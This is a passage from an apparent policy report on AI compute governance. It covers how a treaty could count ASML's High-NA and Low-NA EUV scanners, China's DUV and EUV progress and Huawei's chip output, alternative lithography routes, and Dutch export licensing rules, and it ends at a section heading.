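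Larger masks would remove the problem. A full field shrunk eightfold in one direction needs a mask 264 mm long, so ASML and its customers want to move from 6-by-6-inch masks to 6-by-12-inch ones. ASML and TSMC aim for a pilot line by 2031 and use in production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). With the larger masks, ASML's customers could get 40 per cent more output from the same scanners, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). The 2033 date looks optimistic, because the makers of masks, inspection machines and handling equipment would have to change their products.

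### The machines delivered so far

ASML shipped the first High-NA scanner, an EXE:5000, to Intel in December 2023. According to *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025), ASML built five of that model for research and sent two to Intel and one each to TSMC, Samsung and a laboratory it shares with imec. Each prints about 110 wafers an hour. The production model, the EXE:5200B, followed in July 2025. By September 2026 customers had ten High-NA scanners running, and three more were in transit or being installed.

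Intel says an EXE:5200B weighs 150 tonnes, ships in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It costs $380 million to $400 million, or roughly €350 million. Excluding High-NA machines, ASML's 2025 EUV revenue averages about €230 million per scanner, so a High-NA scanner costs about one and a half times as much as a Low-NA one.

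The High-NA fleet has done little work so far. It had exposed 1.35 million wafers by mid-July 2026, up from 500,000 the previous December (Malik, *The Future Of EUV*). That is an annual rate of about 140,000 exposures per machine, a third of the average for Low-NA scanners. Much of this work was testing and development. High-NA machines also break down more. They were available 84 per cent of the time in July, and ASML wanted to reach 90 per cent by the end of the year and 93 per cent eventually (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*).

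ASML has missed its High-NA dates before. When Intel ordered the first EXE:5200 in January 2022, ASML (2022) promised more than 200 wafers an hour and expected manufacturing to begin in 2025. Production began in 2026, on a few layers of one product, using a machine slower than ASML had promised.

### Who plans to use High-NA, and why

Intel is furthest ahead in using High-NA scanners. In July 2026 it began shipping PC processors, code-named Panther Lake, with some layers printed on High-NA scanners in Oregon. It has also qualified those layers on Low-NA machines, with equal yields, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). So Intel did not need High-NA for this product. Intel says it used High-NA to get extra output from machines it already had and to practice for later processes. It plans much wider use in its 14A process,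 which should reach high volume in 2028.

The Korean memory makers come next, starting with SK hynix, which installed an EXE:5200B in a DRAM fab in September 2025 and can use it at first to make prototypes faster. The Korean reporters 박 and 황 (2026), in *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'*, write that SK hynix aims for volume production in 2028. Samsung has the same target for DRAM because it expects finer resolution to simplify the process and make it more efficient, ASML (2026) reports in a joint announcement. 박 and 황 also give a commercial motive, which is that memory may no longer be scarce by 2028 and cheaper production would then matter more than volume. ASML had earlier told investors to expect DRAM makers to switch in the 2030s, so they would still be ahead of that schedule if they missed the 2028 target by a little. Samsung plans to use High-NA for logic around 2030.

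TSMC matters most for AI because it makes almost all advanced accelerators, and it resisted High-NA the longest. For years it argued that Low-NA scanners could achieve the same result at lower cost. It ruled out High-NA for its A13 and A12 processes, due in 2029. In September 2026 it committed to using High-NA in volume from 2030, which *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV* (van Gerven, 2026) describes as a major shift. TSMC now expects the number of High-NA layers to rise with each process, mainly because AI applications need more complex transistors.

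If these plans hold, High-NA will affect the supply of AI memory from about 2028 and of most AI processors only from 2030. How fast it spreads after that will depend largely on cost. Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that the optics are no longer the main obstacle.

### How many Low-NA scanners one High-NA scanner is worth

For a layer that would otherwise take several Low-NA exposures, the value of a High-NA scanner is

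Low-NA scanners replaced = speed ratio × Low-NA exposures replaced

The speed ratio has to compare the two machines at the same dose. The newest Low-NA model prints 220 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm², or one every 16.4 seconds. If it spends half that time exposing, a wafer takes about 22 seconds at 50 mJ/cm², and the rate drops to 165 an hour. The EXE:5200B prints 175 an hour at that dose, or 135 with stitching. The ratio is therefore about 1.06 for chips that fit into a half field and 0.82 for large AI dies. If the Low-NA machine could use 30 mJ/cm² for its exposures, the ratio for AI dies would be 0.61. The examples below use 0.8.

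For example, a fab might have 100 Low-NA scanners, each making 400,000 exposures a year. Every wafer needs 30 exposures: 18 layers take one each, and four very fine layers take three each, as in the Intel test where one High-NA exposure replaced three. The fab can print 1.33 million wafers a year. Moving the four fine layers to High-NA scanners that each make 320,000 exposures a year would take 17 of them and free 40 Low-NA scanners. Each High-NA scanner then does the work of 2.4 Low-NA ones. If each fine layer had needed only two Low-NA exposures, the ratio would be 1.6.

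A High-NA scanner is worth this much only while the fab still has fine layers to move from its Low-NA scanners. After that, each additional High-NA scanner can only print layers that a Low-NA scanner could print in a single exposure, so it is worth 0.8 Low-NA scanners. The table shows the average value of each High-NA scanner when a fab with 100 Low-NA scanners adds 20 High-NA ones. Only the number of fine layers varies, and a wafer made with Low-NA scanners alone always needs 30 exposures.

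| Fine layers per wafer | If each takes two Low-NA exposures | If each takes three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 or more | 1.6 | 2.4 |

For DRAM, which needs no stitching, all of these values would be about 30 per cent higher.

Chipmakers' buying decisions suggest which rows apply today. A High-NA scanner costs 1.5 times as much as a Low-NA scanner, so on purchase price alone it has to replace at least 1.5 of them to pay for itself. It also saves masks and etching steps, which lowers the break-even point. TSMC, which knows its own layers better than any outsider, chose to do without High-NA until 2030, so a High-NA scanner would probably replace fewer than 1.5 Low-NA scanners in its processes of the late 2020s. TSMC may also have wanted others to deal with the new machine's early faults.

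Future machines will change the speed ratio. ASML plans to speed up High-NA scanners with stitching from 135 wafers an hour to 180 by the end of the decade. But Low-NA scanners are getting faster too, and if they reach 330 wafers an hour by 2030, the ratio for AI dies will fall to about 0.7. Larger masks would raise it again, but not before 2033. ASML also plans an EXE:5600 that processes more than 250 wafers an hour, but has given no firm date for it.

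### Whether a treaty could still count machines

At the end of 2026, a treaty could count each High-NA scanner as one machine with little error. Even if each of the 13 delivered or on their way were worth 2.4 Low-NA scanners, the count would be too low by the equivalent of 18 Low-NA scanners, less than 5 per cent of the world's EUV capacity.

A simple count, which treats each High-NA scanner as one Low-NA scanner, would become inaccurate only slowly. ASML said in October 2025 that it expected larger High-NA shipments only from 2028, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a transcript of its call with analysts. If ASML delivered seven in 2027 and 20 a year from 2028, there would be 100 High-NA scanners at the end of 2031, beside 885 Low-NA ones on the middle path. If each High-NA scanner were worth 2.4 Low-NA ones, the simple count would miss 12 per cent of total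 capacity at that point and 15 per cent by the end of 2036. AI compute per exposure has recently grown by about 38 per cent a year, so the treaty's conversion ratio would need larger corrections for better chips than for High-NA.

However, a simple count would give states a reason to change which scanners they buy. If the fab in the example had a quota of 100 machines of any kind, its best mix would be 78 Low-NA and 22 High-NA scanners, which would print 30 per cent more wafers. With ten fine layers per wafer instead of four, the best mix would print 57 per cent more. Rich states with the most advanced fabs would benefit first, and states that make older chips would gain almost nothing.

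Giving High-NA scanners more weight in the count would close most of this gap, and the transition to High-NA requires no more drastic change. The parties could start by counting each High-NA scanner as two. That is probably too high for AI logic in the 2020s, but the main effect of too high a weight is that some fabs will keep using Low-NA scanners and pay more per wafer, whereas too low a weight lets states add capacity that the treaty does not count.

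Intel could supply the best evidence for setting the weight. It prints the same layers of the same product on both kinds of scanner at equal yields, so its records show exactly how many Low-NA exposures each High-NA exposure replaces. Other chipmakers will have similar records from their trials but will be reluctant to share them, because the number of exposures per layer reveals a lot about a manufacturing process.

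The weight should depend on numerical aperture, not on model name or speed. ASML already uses wafer stages developed for High-NA in its Low-NA scanners, which is partly why the newest ones are so fast, and it intends to build all its EUV scanners on a common platform. A definition based on other components would soon fail to distinguish High-NA from Low-NA scanners.

### Zeiss and the next aperture

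High-NA makes ASML's monopoly harder to break, since the larger mirrors need even more accurate polishing and only Zeiss has made them. It does not make Zeiss more important to the treaty, because Low-NA scanners cannot work without Zeiss's mirrors either. A state that built its own Low-NA scanner could print most High-NA patterns with two or three exposures, so withholding High-NA would raise its costs but not stop it.

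A different optical design might one day reduce the dependence on Zeiss. Shintake (2025), in *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography*, proposes a projector with only four mirrors in a straight line, each with a hole in the middle for the light to pass through. Its NA would be 0.5, or 0.7 in a more ambitious version. The image would be distorted by a few thousandths of a millimetre at the edge, enough to blur it if the mask and wafer moved during the exposure as they do now. Shintake would therefore keep both still and print a field of 18 by 18 mm. That is a quarter smaller in area than High-NA's field, so AI dies would need even more stitching. The design is only a calculation so far, and anyone who built it would still need mirrors about as accurate as Zeiss's.

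Hyper-NA is ASML's name for a possible successor to its High-NA scanners. Its numerical aperture would be at least 0.75, and *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution* (2024) also mentions 0.85. At k1 = 0.32, these apertures give resolutions of 5.8 and 5.1 nm. At 0.75, the depth of focus would be about half that of High-NA. Jos Benschop, who directs research at ASML, said in 2026 that chipmakers would probably need the next step by the second half of the 2030s.

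Hyper-NA optics would not have to be much larger than High-NA optics if the last mirror sat closer to the wafer, Benschop explained in an interview covered by van Gerven (2025) in *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics*. Polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, is a harder problem. At hyper-NA's steep angles, waves with one of the two polarisations nearly cancel the image's contrast. A filter could remove them, but it would also block light and make the machine slower and more expensive, according to an article reposted on SemiWiki.

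ASML has not committed to building Hyper-NA scanners, and Fouquet says the company will build them only when customers need them and the business case makes sense. High-NA took more than two years from its first delivery to its first volume product. On a similar schedule, a Hyper-NA scanner delivered in 2035 would print few chips for sale before 2037, so a treaty running from 2027 to 2036 would need a weight for Hyper-NA only in its last years, if at all.

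## Testing whether advanced chips can be made without ASML's EUV scanners

A cap on EUV scanners limits AI only as long as nobody can make advanced chips in large numbers without them. The Chinese contract chipmaker SMIC already prints AI processors with DUV scanners, and Huawei sells hundreds of thousands of them. China is also developing its own EUV scanner, and a few companies elsewhere want to replace ASML's light source or the whole machine. None of these alternatives is likely to supply a tenth of the world's new AI compute before 2030, but DUV could do so soon afterwards if a treaty held down EUV production.

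### Printing one layer in several steps

An immersion DUV scanner can print lines 38 nm wide with gaps of 38 nm between them, a pitch of 76 nm. Fabs get finer lines by multi-patterning, which means building up one dense layer in several steps. SMIC's newest process has a pitch of 32.5 nm on its tightest layers, and the fab gets there roughly as follows:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 130 nm. The fab etches them into a temporary layer, which leaves a row of ridges.
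2. A machine coats the ridges with a thin, even film. An etching step then removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of each ridge.
3. The fab dissolves the ridges. Two thin walls remain where each ridge stood, so the pitch is now 65 nm.
4. The fab uses these walls as new ridges and repeats the coating, etching and dissolving, which brings the pitch down to 32.5 nm.
5. The scanner prints the places where lines have to end, because the earlier steps produce only unbroken parallel lines. These cuts often sit too close together for a single DUV exposure.

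A standard EUV scanner could print the finished pattern in one exposure.

Most of the extra cost of using DUV instead of EUV comes from coating, etching and failed chips, rather than scanner time. ASML's fastest immersion machines print about 300 wafers an hour and cost roughly €75 million, a third of the price of a Low-NA EUV scanner. Four DUV exposures at that speed take 48 seconds per wafer, while one EUV exposure at the newest model's rated speed takes 16. The fab therefore needs three times as much scanner time, but on a machine that costs a third as much. Coating errors can cause chips to fail because the film's thickness sets the position of the lines. A film one nanometre too thick puts lines in the wrong place across the whole wafer.

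Making 7 nm chips with DUV alone is a well-tested method. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, a year before it sold any made with EUV.

### What SMIC has made

SMIC says little about its most advanced processes, so most of the evidence comes from companies that buy phones, take out the chips and measure them. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC's second 7 nm-class process, N+2, appeared in a Huawei phone chip in 2023, and repeats the view that N+2 closely copied TSMC's process. In December 2025 the Canadian firm TechInsights identified a third generation, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 denser than N+2 but still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

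SemiAnalysis took the same chip apart. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, answer their own question with a qualified yes, since Intel's latest PC processors use a pitch of 36 nm. They call the comparison incomplete, and with reason, because Intel's process is denser overall and far more efficient. The number of transistors per square millimetre is a fairer measure:

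| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Uses EUV |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Yes |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | No |
| SMIC N+4 (planned) | 137 | No |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Yes |

SMIC has matched a TSMC process that uses some EUV, but Nvidia's Rubin is twice as dense as anything SMIC sells. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as leading phone chips from three years ago and uses more energy than current ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

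Forecasters disagree slightly about how dense SMIC's chips can get with DUV. SemiAnalysis thinks N+4 could approach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, and N+5 might reach that of Intel's 18A if SMIC also moves the power wiring to the back of the chip. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at 5 nm-class density until at least the end of the decade, because each further step needs more complicated multi-patterning. Under either forecast, TSMC's chips will probably stay about twice as dense as SMIC's.

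Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expects SMIC's N+3 process to have serious yield problems because of its tight pitch. Huawei shrank the two dies in its AI processors from about 665 mm² each in the 2025 Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² each in the 2026 Ascend 950. Epoch AI believes it did this to lose fewer dies to defects.

In a simple model where defects fall at random, the share of working dies shrinks exponentially with area. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect rate, 35 per cent of 400 mm² dies would work, as would 18 per cent of 665 mm² dies and 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies, which are about the size of Rubin's.

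At a yield of 35 per cent, an SMIC wafer produces about 50 good Ascend 950 dies. After packaging losses, these are enough for 24 processors, each with about half the 8-bit computing power of an H100, so the wafer supplies about 12 H100-equivalents. A TSMC wafer of Rubin dies supplies 70 to 120 H100-equivalents. If SMIC raised its yield to 60 per cent, each of its wafers would supply about 20. A Chinese fab therefore needs several times as many wafers as TSMC to supply the same compute, and each wafer also takes extra steps to make.

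Such wafers must be expensive, but SMIC's customers have few other suppliers. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that the company was using 93.7 per cent of its capacity and that its quarterly profit had nearly tripled to $479 million. These figures cover all of SMIC's products, most of them much less advanced, but they suggest that high costs alone will not make SMIC stop producing the advanced wafers.

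### How much AI compute DUV has supplied

Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives the best physical evidence of what China can do without EUV. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its computing power from satellite images in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which limits how much power the servers can draw. They then identified which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened.

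By this method, the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site uses 170 megawatts and projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. At the present ratio of computing power to electricity, a gigawatt of these servers would supply about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what a gigawatt of Rubin supplies.

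Horinger is weak evidence about SMIC, because a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect. But Huawei's suppliers probably made most of these parts with DUV too, because TSMC's original 7 nm process and the older kinds of HBM don't need EUV. So the site probably shows what the best fabs can do with DUV, which is more than SMIC can do.

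Those stockpiles are running out. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In the full version of the study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Half of Huawei's processors use slower memory instead of HBM, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

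In an article arguing for export controls, the Council on Foreign Relations makes the starker claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's total for 2026, though it fits the part of Huawei's production that relies on Chinese HBM.

Other reports agree that Huawei cannot make enough chips. Shilov (2026) writes that Huawei has postponed selling AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's output. The order would supply about as much compute as Horinger does now and would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to run its models on the chips and has no plans to train on them.

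*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) suggests faster progress. It reports a claim that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio, filling the site would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 production, so most of the building is probably empty or waiting for chips from several makers.

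Observers also disagree about what limits Huawei's AI chip production. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, point to SMIC's limited production. Huawei takes 43 per cent of that production and its rival Cambricon 11 per cent, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. Epoch AI points to memory instead, and the wafer figures above support Epoch AI's explanation. Huawei's 1.1 million Ascend 950s would need only about 27,000 to 46,000 wafers a year, while 40 million phone chips would need well over 100,000. If logic wafers were the tightest limit, Huawei could make several times as many AI chips by making fewer phones.

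Memory supply will limit Huawei less as Chinese production grows. The memory maker CXMT, which has no EUV scanners, may raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in an optimistic case for 2030. At 20 H100-equivalents per wafer, that would take 600,000 to 900,000 logic wafers, about a fifth of the 3 and 5 nm wafers that TSMC sold in 2025.

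If each wafer needed 60 immersion exposures and each scanner made 1.5 million exposures a year, only 24 to 36 scanners could print 600,000 to 900,000 wafers a year. Chinese fabs already own far more immersion scanners than that, although most of them print simpler chips. China still depends on ASML for new ones. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that Chinese firms began producing their own in July 2026. According to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, they aim to make five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

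Huawei also hopes to get round the limits of lithography by stacking two layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint in its first stacked phone chip, and plans to use the technique in an AI chip in 2030. Stacking shortens connections and saves power, but SMIC still has to print both layers, so the number of transistors it gets from each wafer barely changes.

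### China's own EUV scanner

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that China had a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers, working under false names, had finished it early that year. Huawei coordinated thousands of people at companies and state institutes. The machine fills almost a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

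The account rests mainly on two anonymous sources, but it contains many checkable details, and later reporting supports the main point. In October 2026 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). James found in August that the prototype had still made no chips. China was still far behind ASML in October, according to Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026).

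The optics are the weakest part, as one would expect given how hard Zeiss's mirrors are to make. A state institute in Changchun developed an optical system that got the prototype working, but Reuters's sources said it needed much more refinement. The team also took parts from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used some components from Nikon and Canon. A prototype built this way proves that the design works, but a production line can't rely on second-hand parts for long.

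The light source is better documented. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that it says is 90 per cent Chinese-made. It is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's current sources produce more than 250 watts. On ASML's older 3400C, a 15-watt source would increase the exposure time at a normal dose from about 16 seconds per wafer to four and a half minutes, so the machine would print about 13 wafers an hour. Mirrors that reflected slightly less light than Zeiss's could halve that rate.

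ASML doubled the power of its source about once a year during development. At that rate, Langdao Silex would need four years to go from 15 watts to 250, so three to five years is a plausible estimate for power alone. The source would then have to run continuously without coating the mirrors in tin.

ASML's history gives a rough timetable for the rest. The last two columns of the table below assume that China's 2025 prototype corresponds to the one ASML told Reuters it built in 2001.

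| Stage | ASML | China, at ASML's pace | China, in half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype produces EUV light | 2001 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Full-size prototype prints test wafers | 2006 | 2030 | 2028 |
| A working test chip | 2008 | 2032 | 2029 |
| First production scanner delivered | 2013 | 2037 | 2031 |
| Chips on sale | 2019 | 2043 | 2034 |
| More than 50 scanners sold in a year | 2023 | 2047 | 2036 |

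In 2008, AMD and IBM made a working chip, using one of ASML's prototype EUV scanners to print a single layer. Nobody sold chips made with EUV until 11 years later. If China makes a working chip with its own EUV scanner in 2028 or 2030, it will have shown that the scanner can print a usable pattern at least once, but it may still be many years from a machine that a fab can rely on.

China could well develop EUV scanners faster than ASML did. It knows that the technology works and roughly how, it has hired people who built it, and it doesn't need to persuade customers to pay. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the project was clearly feasible and that only the timing was uncertain. But China has to learn to make the mirrors and lasers that ASML could buy from Zeiss and Trumpf.

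China has been slow to develop DUV scanners. The Chinese lithography company SMEE has been at work since 2002, and ASML shipped its first immersion scanners about two years later. China reached limited production of immersion scanners only in 2026, although they are much simpler than EUV scanners. It therefore seems optimistic to expect China to complete the whole EUV programme in half the time ASML took, though it could complete the early stages that quickly.

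Building scanners in volume is a further problem. If ASML's output followed the middle path and AI took 60 per cent of capacity, about 530 scanners would be printing AI chips at the end of 2031. To match a tenth of that capacity, China would need more than 50 scanners as good as ASML's, or over 500 if each printed 13 wafers an hour and worked half the time.

### Accelerators, X-rays and stamps

The American company xLight wants to replace the tin source with a free-electron laser. In this laser, a particle accelerator brings electrons to almost the speed of light and sends them between rows of magnets, which swing them from side to side so that they emit EUV light. The process produces no tin debris. One laser could supply up to 20 scanners, but a fault in the accelerator would stop all of them. In December 2025 the US government offered xLight up to $150 million, and the company said it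 hoped to print its first wafers in 2028. It had not yet shown its laser running a scanner.

xLight does not threaten ASML's monopoly, because its light would go into ASML's scanners and reflect off Zeiss's mirrors. If it worked, it would raise output per scanner in the same way as ASML's own 1,000-watt source. The same idea would help China more. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing are working on another kind of accelerator source, and with German colleagues they demonstrated its basic mechanism in 2021. An accelerator would let China avoid the tin source, though it would still need the mirrors.

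Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, aims to replace the whole scanner. It also uses an accelerator, but to make X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. When it announced its plans in October 2025, it had raised about $100 million and showed printed features 12 nm across, close to what a High-NA scanner can do. It plans to run its own fabs and to make chips in 2028. Printing small features is the easier part, and IBM and others did it with X-rays decades ago. Substrate had not published evidence of a working chip, nor a measured defect rate or the speed of a production machine. Its budget was also far smaller than the roughly €6 billion spent on bringing EUV to market.

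Nanoimprint lithography stamps the pattern into liquid resist instead of projecting it with light. The machine then hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the stamp off. This is the only one of the three alternatives that customers can buy. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in October 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas a year later. Canon says the machine prints lines 14 nm wide, narrow enough for 5 nm-class chips, and costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner.

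The nanoimprint stamp touches the wafer, however, so a speck of dust can spoil both. The stamp must also carry the pattern at its final size, while the pattern on an EUV mask can be four times larger. Fabs can tolerate some defects in memory chips, which have spare cells to replace faulty ones, and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia has tested nanoimprint for years. No chipmaker has adopted it for advanced logic. A Chinese company, Prinano, delivered a similar machine in 2025, so Japan alone could not keep the method from China.

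A more distant possibility is to make transistors from different materials. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) reports that a Chinese start-up plans to use materials a few atoms thick to make 5 nm-class chips without EUV by 2029. The best-known processor made from such materials, which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published in 2025, had 5,900 transistors. An AI accelerator has tens of billions, so 2029 is not a credible date for AI chips.

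### Whether AI speeds up the work

The clearest documented case of AI helping lithography is in calculating masks. Light blurs fine patterns, so engineers distort the mask to make the blurred image come out right, which takes an enormous amount of computing. In March 2024, Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting Nvidia's mask software into production. Nvidia said that graphics chips had made the process about 40 times faster and that generative AI had then doubled that speed. Faster mask calculation helps anyone who owns a scanner, and it may help DUV fabs most because multi-patterning needs more masks.

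Published evidence of AI shortening the development of a scanner's mirrors or light source is much harder to find. AI could help with some of that work, such as designing optics, writing control software or finding patterns in test data. Other parts depend on physical processes. Zeiss takes months to make a single EUV mirror, and a light source has to run for thousands of hours before anyone knows how long it lasts. The length of tasks that AI can do is doubling every few months, so the time ASML took to develop EUV may be a poor guide to the 2030s. A state with good AI models could plausibly save a few years, mostly on design and diagnosis.

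### How long the monopoly will last

The next table lists the published forecasts for each route. The last column gives an estimate of when the route could supply a tenth of the new AI compute the world produces each year.

| Route | Published forecast | A tenth of new AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| DUV multi-patterning | 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year from Huawei in 2030, in an optimistic case (Epoch AI) | 2030–2032 under a tight cap on EUV; 2033 or later without one |
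| Chinese EUV scanner | Working chips in 2028 (Chinese government) or 2030 (people close to the project), both from Reuters; home-made advanced scanners after 2030 (Epoch AI) | 2036–2042 |
| Accelerator light source | First wafers in 2028 (xLight) | Depends on ASML's scanners |
| X-ray lithography | Chips in 2028 (Substrate) | 2035 or later, if ever |
| Nanoimprint | No date for AI logic (Canon) | Late 2030s, if ever |
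| Chips from ultra-thin materials | 5 nm-class by 2029 (the start-up, from CNews) | After 2040, if ever |

The treaty itself would affect when DUV production becomes significant. A tighter cap on EUV scanners would raise the share of the world's AI compute made with DUV scanners, which the cap doesn't cover. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If that doubled by 2030, the optimistic estimate of Huawei's output, 12 to 18 million, would be 6 to 9 per cent of Nvidia's and a smaller share of the world's. But if the parties froze the number of EUV scanners at 360 and a quarter of them made AI chips, that quarter would produce 26 GW of chips a year, equal to 44 million H100s at Rubin's performance. Huawei's output would then be 21 to 29 per cent of the combined total.

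A state that only wants enough compute for one large training run doesn't have to wait until 2030, because Huawei already makes enough chips for that. Limiting EUV scanners can't stop such a state from training large models, though it can keep the state far behind the leaders.

ASML's monopoly on the machines themselves looks much safer. It is very likely (more than 95 per cent) that nobody else will sell EUV scanners in volume before the end of 2030, because China had not made a working chip with its prototype by the summer of 2026. The monopoly has perhaps a 75 per cent chance of lasting through 2035, and probably a less than even chance of lasting until 2040. Negotiators could therefore rely on it for a first period of about five years. A working chip from Shenzhen, or a Chinese light source that held 100 watts for weeks, would be a reason to expect the monopoly to end sooner.

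## Learning from export controls and judging which states would agree

While ASML's monopoly lasts, a few governments can decide who gets EUV scanners, and they have used that power against China since 2019. Nobody has shown that a complete ASML EUV scanner ever reached China. Controls on DUV scanners have worked less well, because Chinese fabs bought large numbers before the rules tightened. Export controls only require the supplying states to agree, but a treaty limiting China's compute would also need China's consent. The bills now before the US Congress offer China nothing in return for that consent.

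### Dutch licences

In 2019 the Dutch government let the licence for ASML's one planned EUV sale to China expire. It didn't need a new law, because EUV scanners were already on the list of sensitive goods whose export all EU members control. The best DUV scanners were not covered because of the constant k1 in the list's formula for feature size. The list covered scanners that could print features of 45 nm or less, and the formula set k1 at 0.35. For an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result is 50 nm, so ASML could sell the machine without a licence.

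The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced a change in March 2023. Her letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), gives three aims for controls on chip technology: to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other unwanted uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. She would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which militarily useful goods to control. But the group decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block a proposal. The Netherlands therefore drew up its own list, as EU law allows on grounds of public security.

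Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the new order published that June, forbids companies to export listed machines, parts, software or technology from the EU without the minister's licence. It sets k1 at 0.25, which gives a resolution of 36 nm for the same immersion scanner, so the order covers it. It also sets a threshold for overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up one pattern on another and matters most in multi-patterning. The government extended the list in 2024, through Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), and again in 2025, as Reuters reported.

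| Published | In force | Equipment added |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Immersion DUV scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less |
| 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | Immersion DUV scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm |
| 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

Exporters have to name the end user, and the minister can withdraw a licence later for reasons of foreign or security policy. The government soon used this power, and in late 2023 it partly revoked a licence for two DUV models bound for China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

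The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls its export rules "country-neutral", and the government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that officials judge each application separately. Reuters reports that the Netherlands introduced the rules under American pressure to limit shipments to China, which is surely closer to their purpose. The neutral wording would still suit a treaty, since the same text could apply to any state.

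The rules also take little work to administer. Officials expected the 2023 order to bring 24 applications at first and 20 a year afterwards, and the 2024 extension to bring nine at first and then five a year. A treaty body that licensed a hundred EUV scanners a year would need only a small office for the paperwork.

### American rules on Dutch machines

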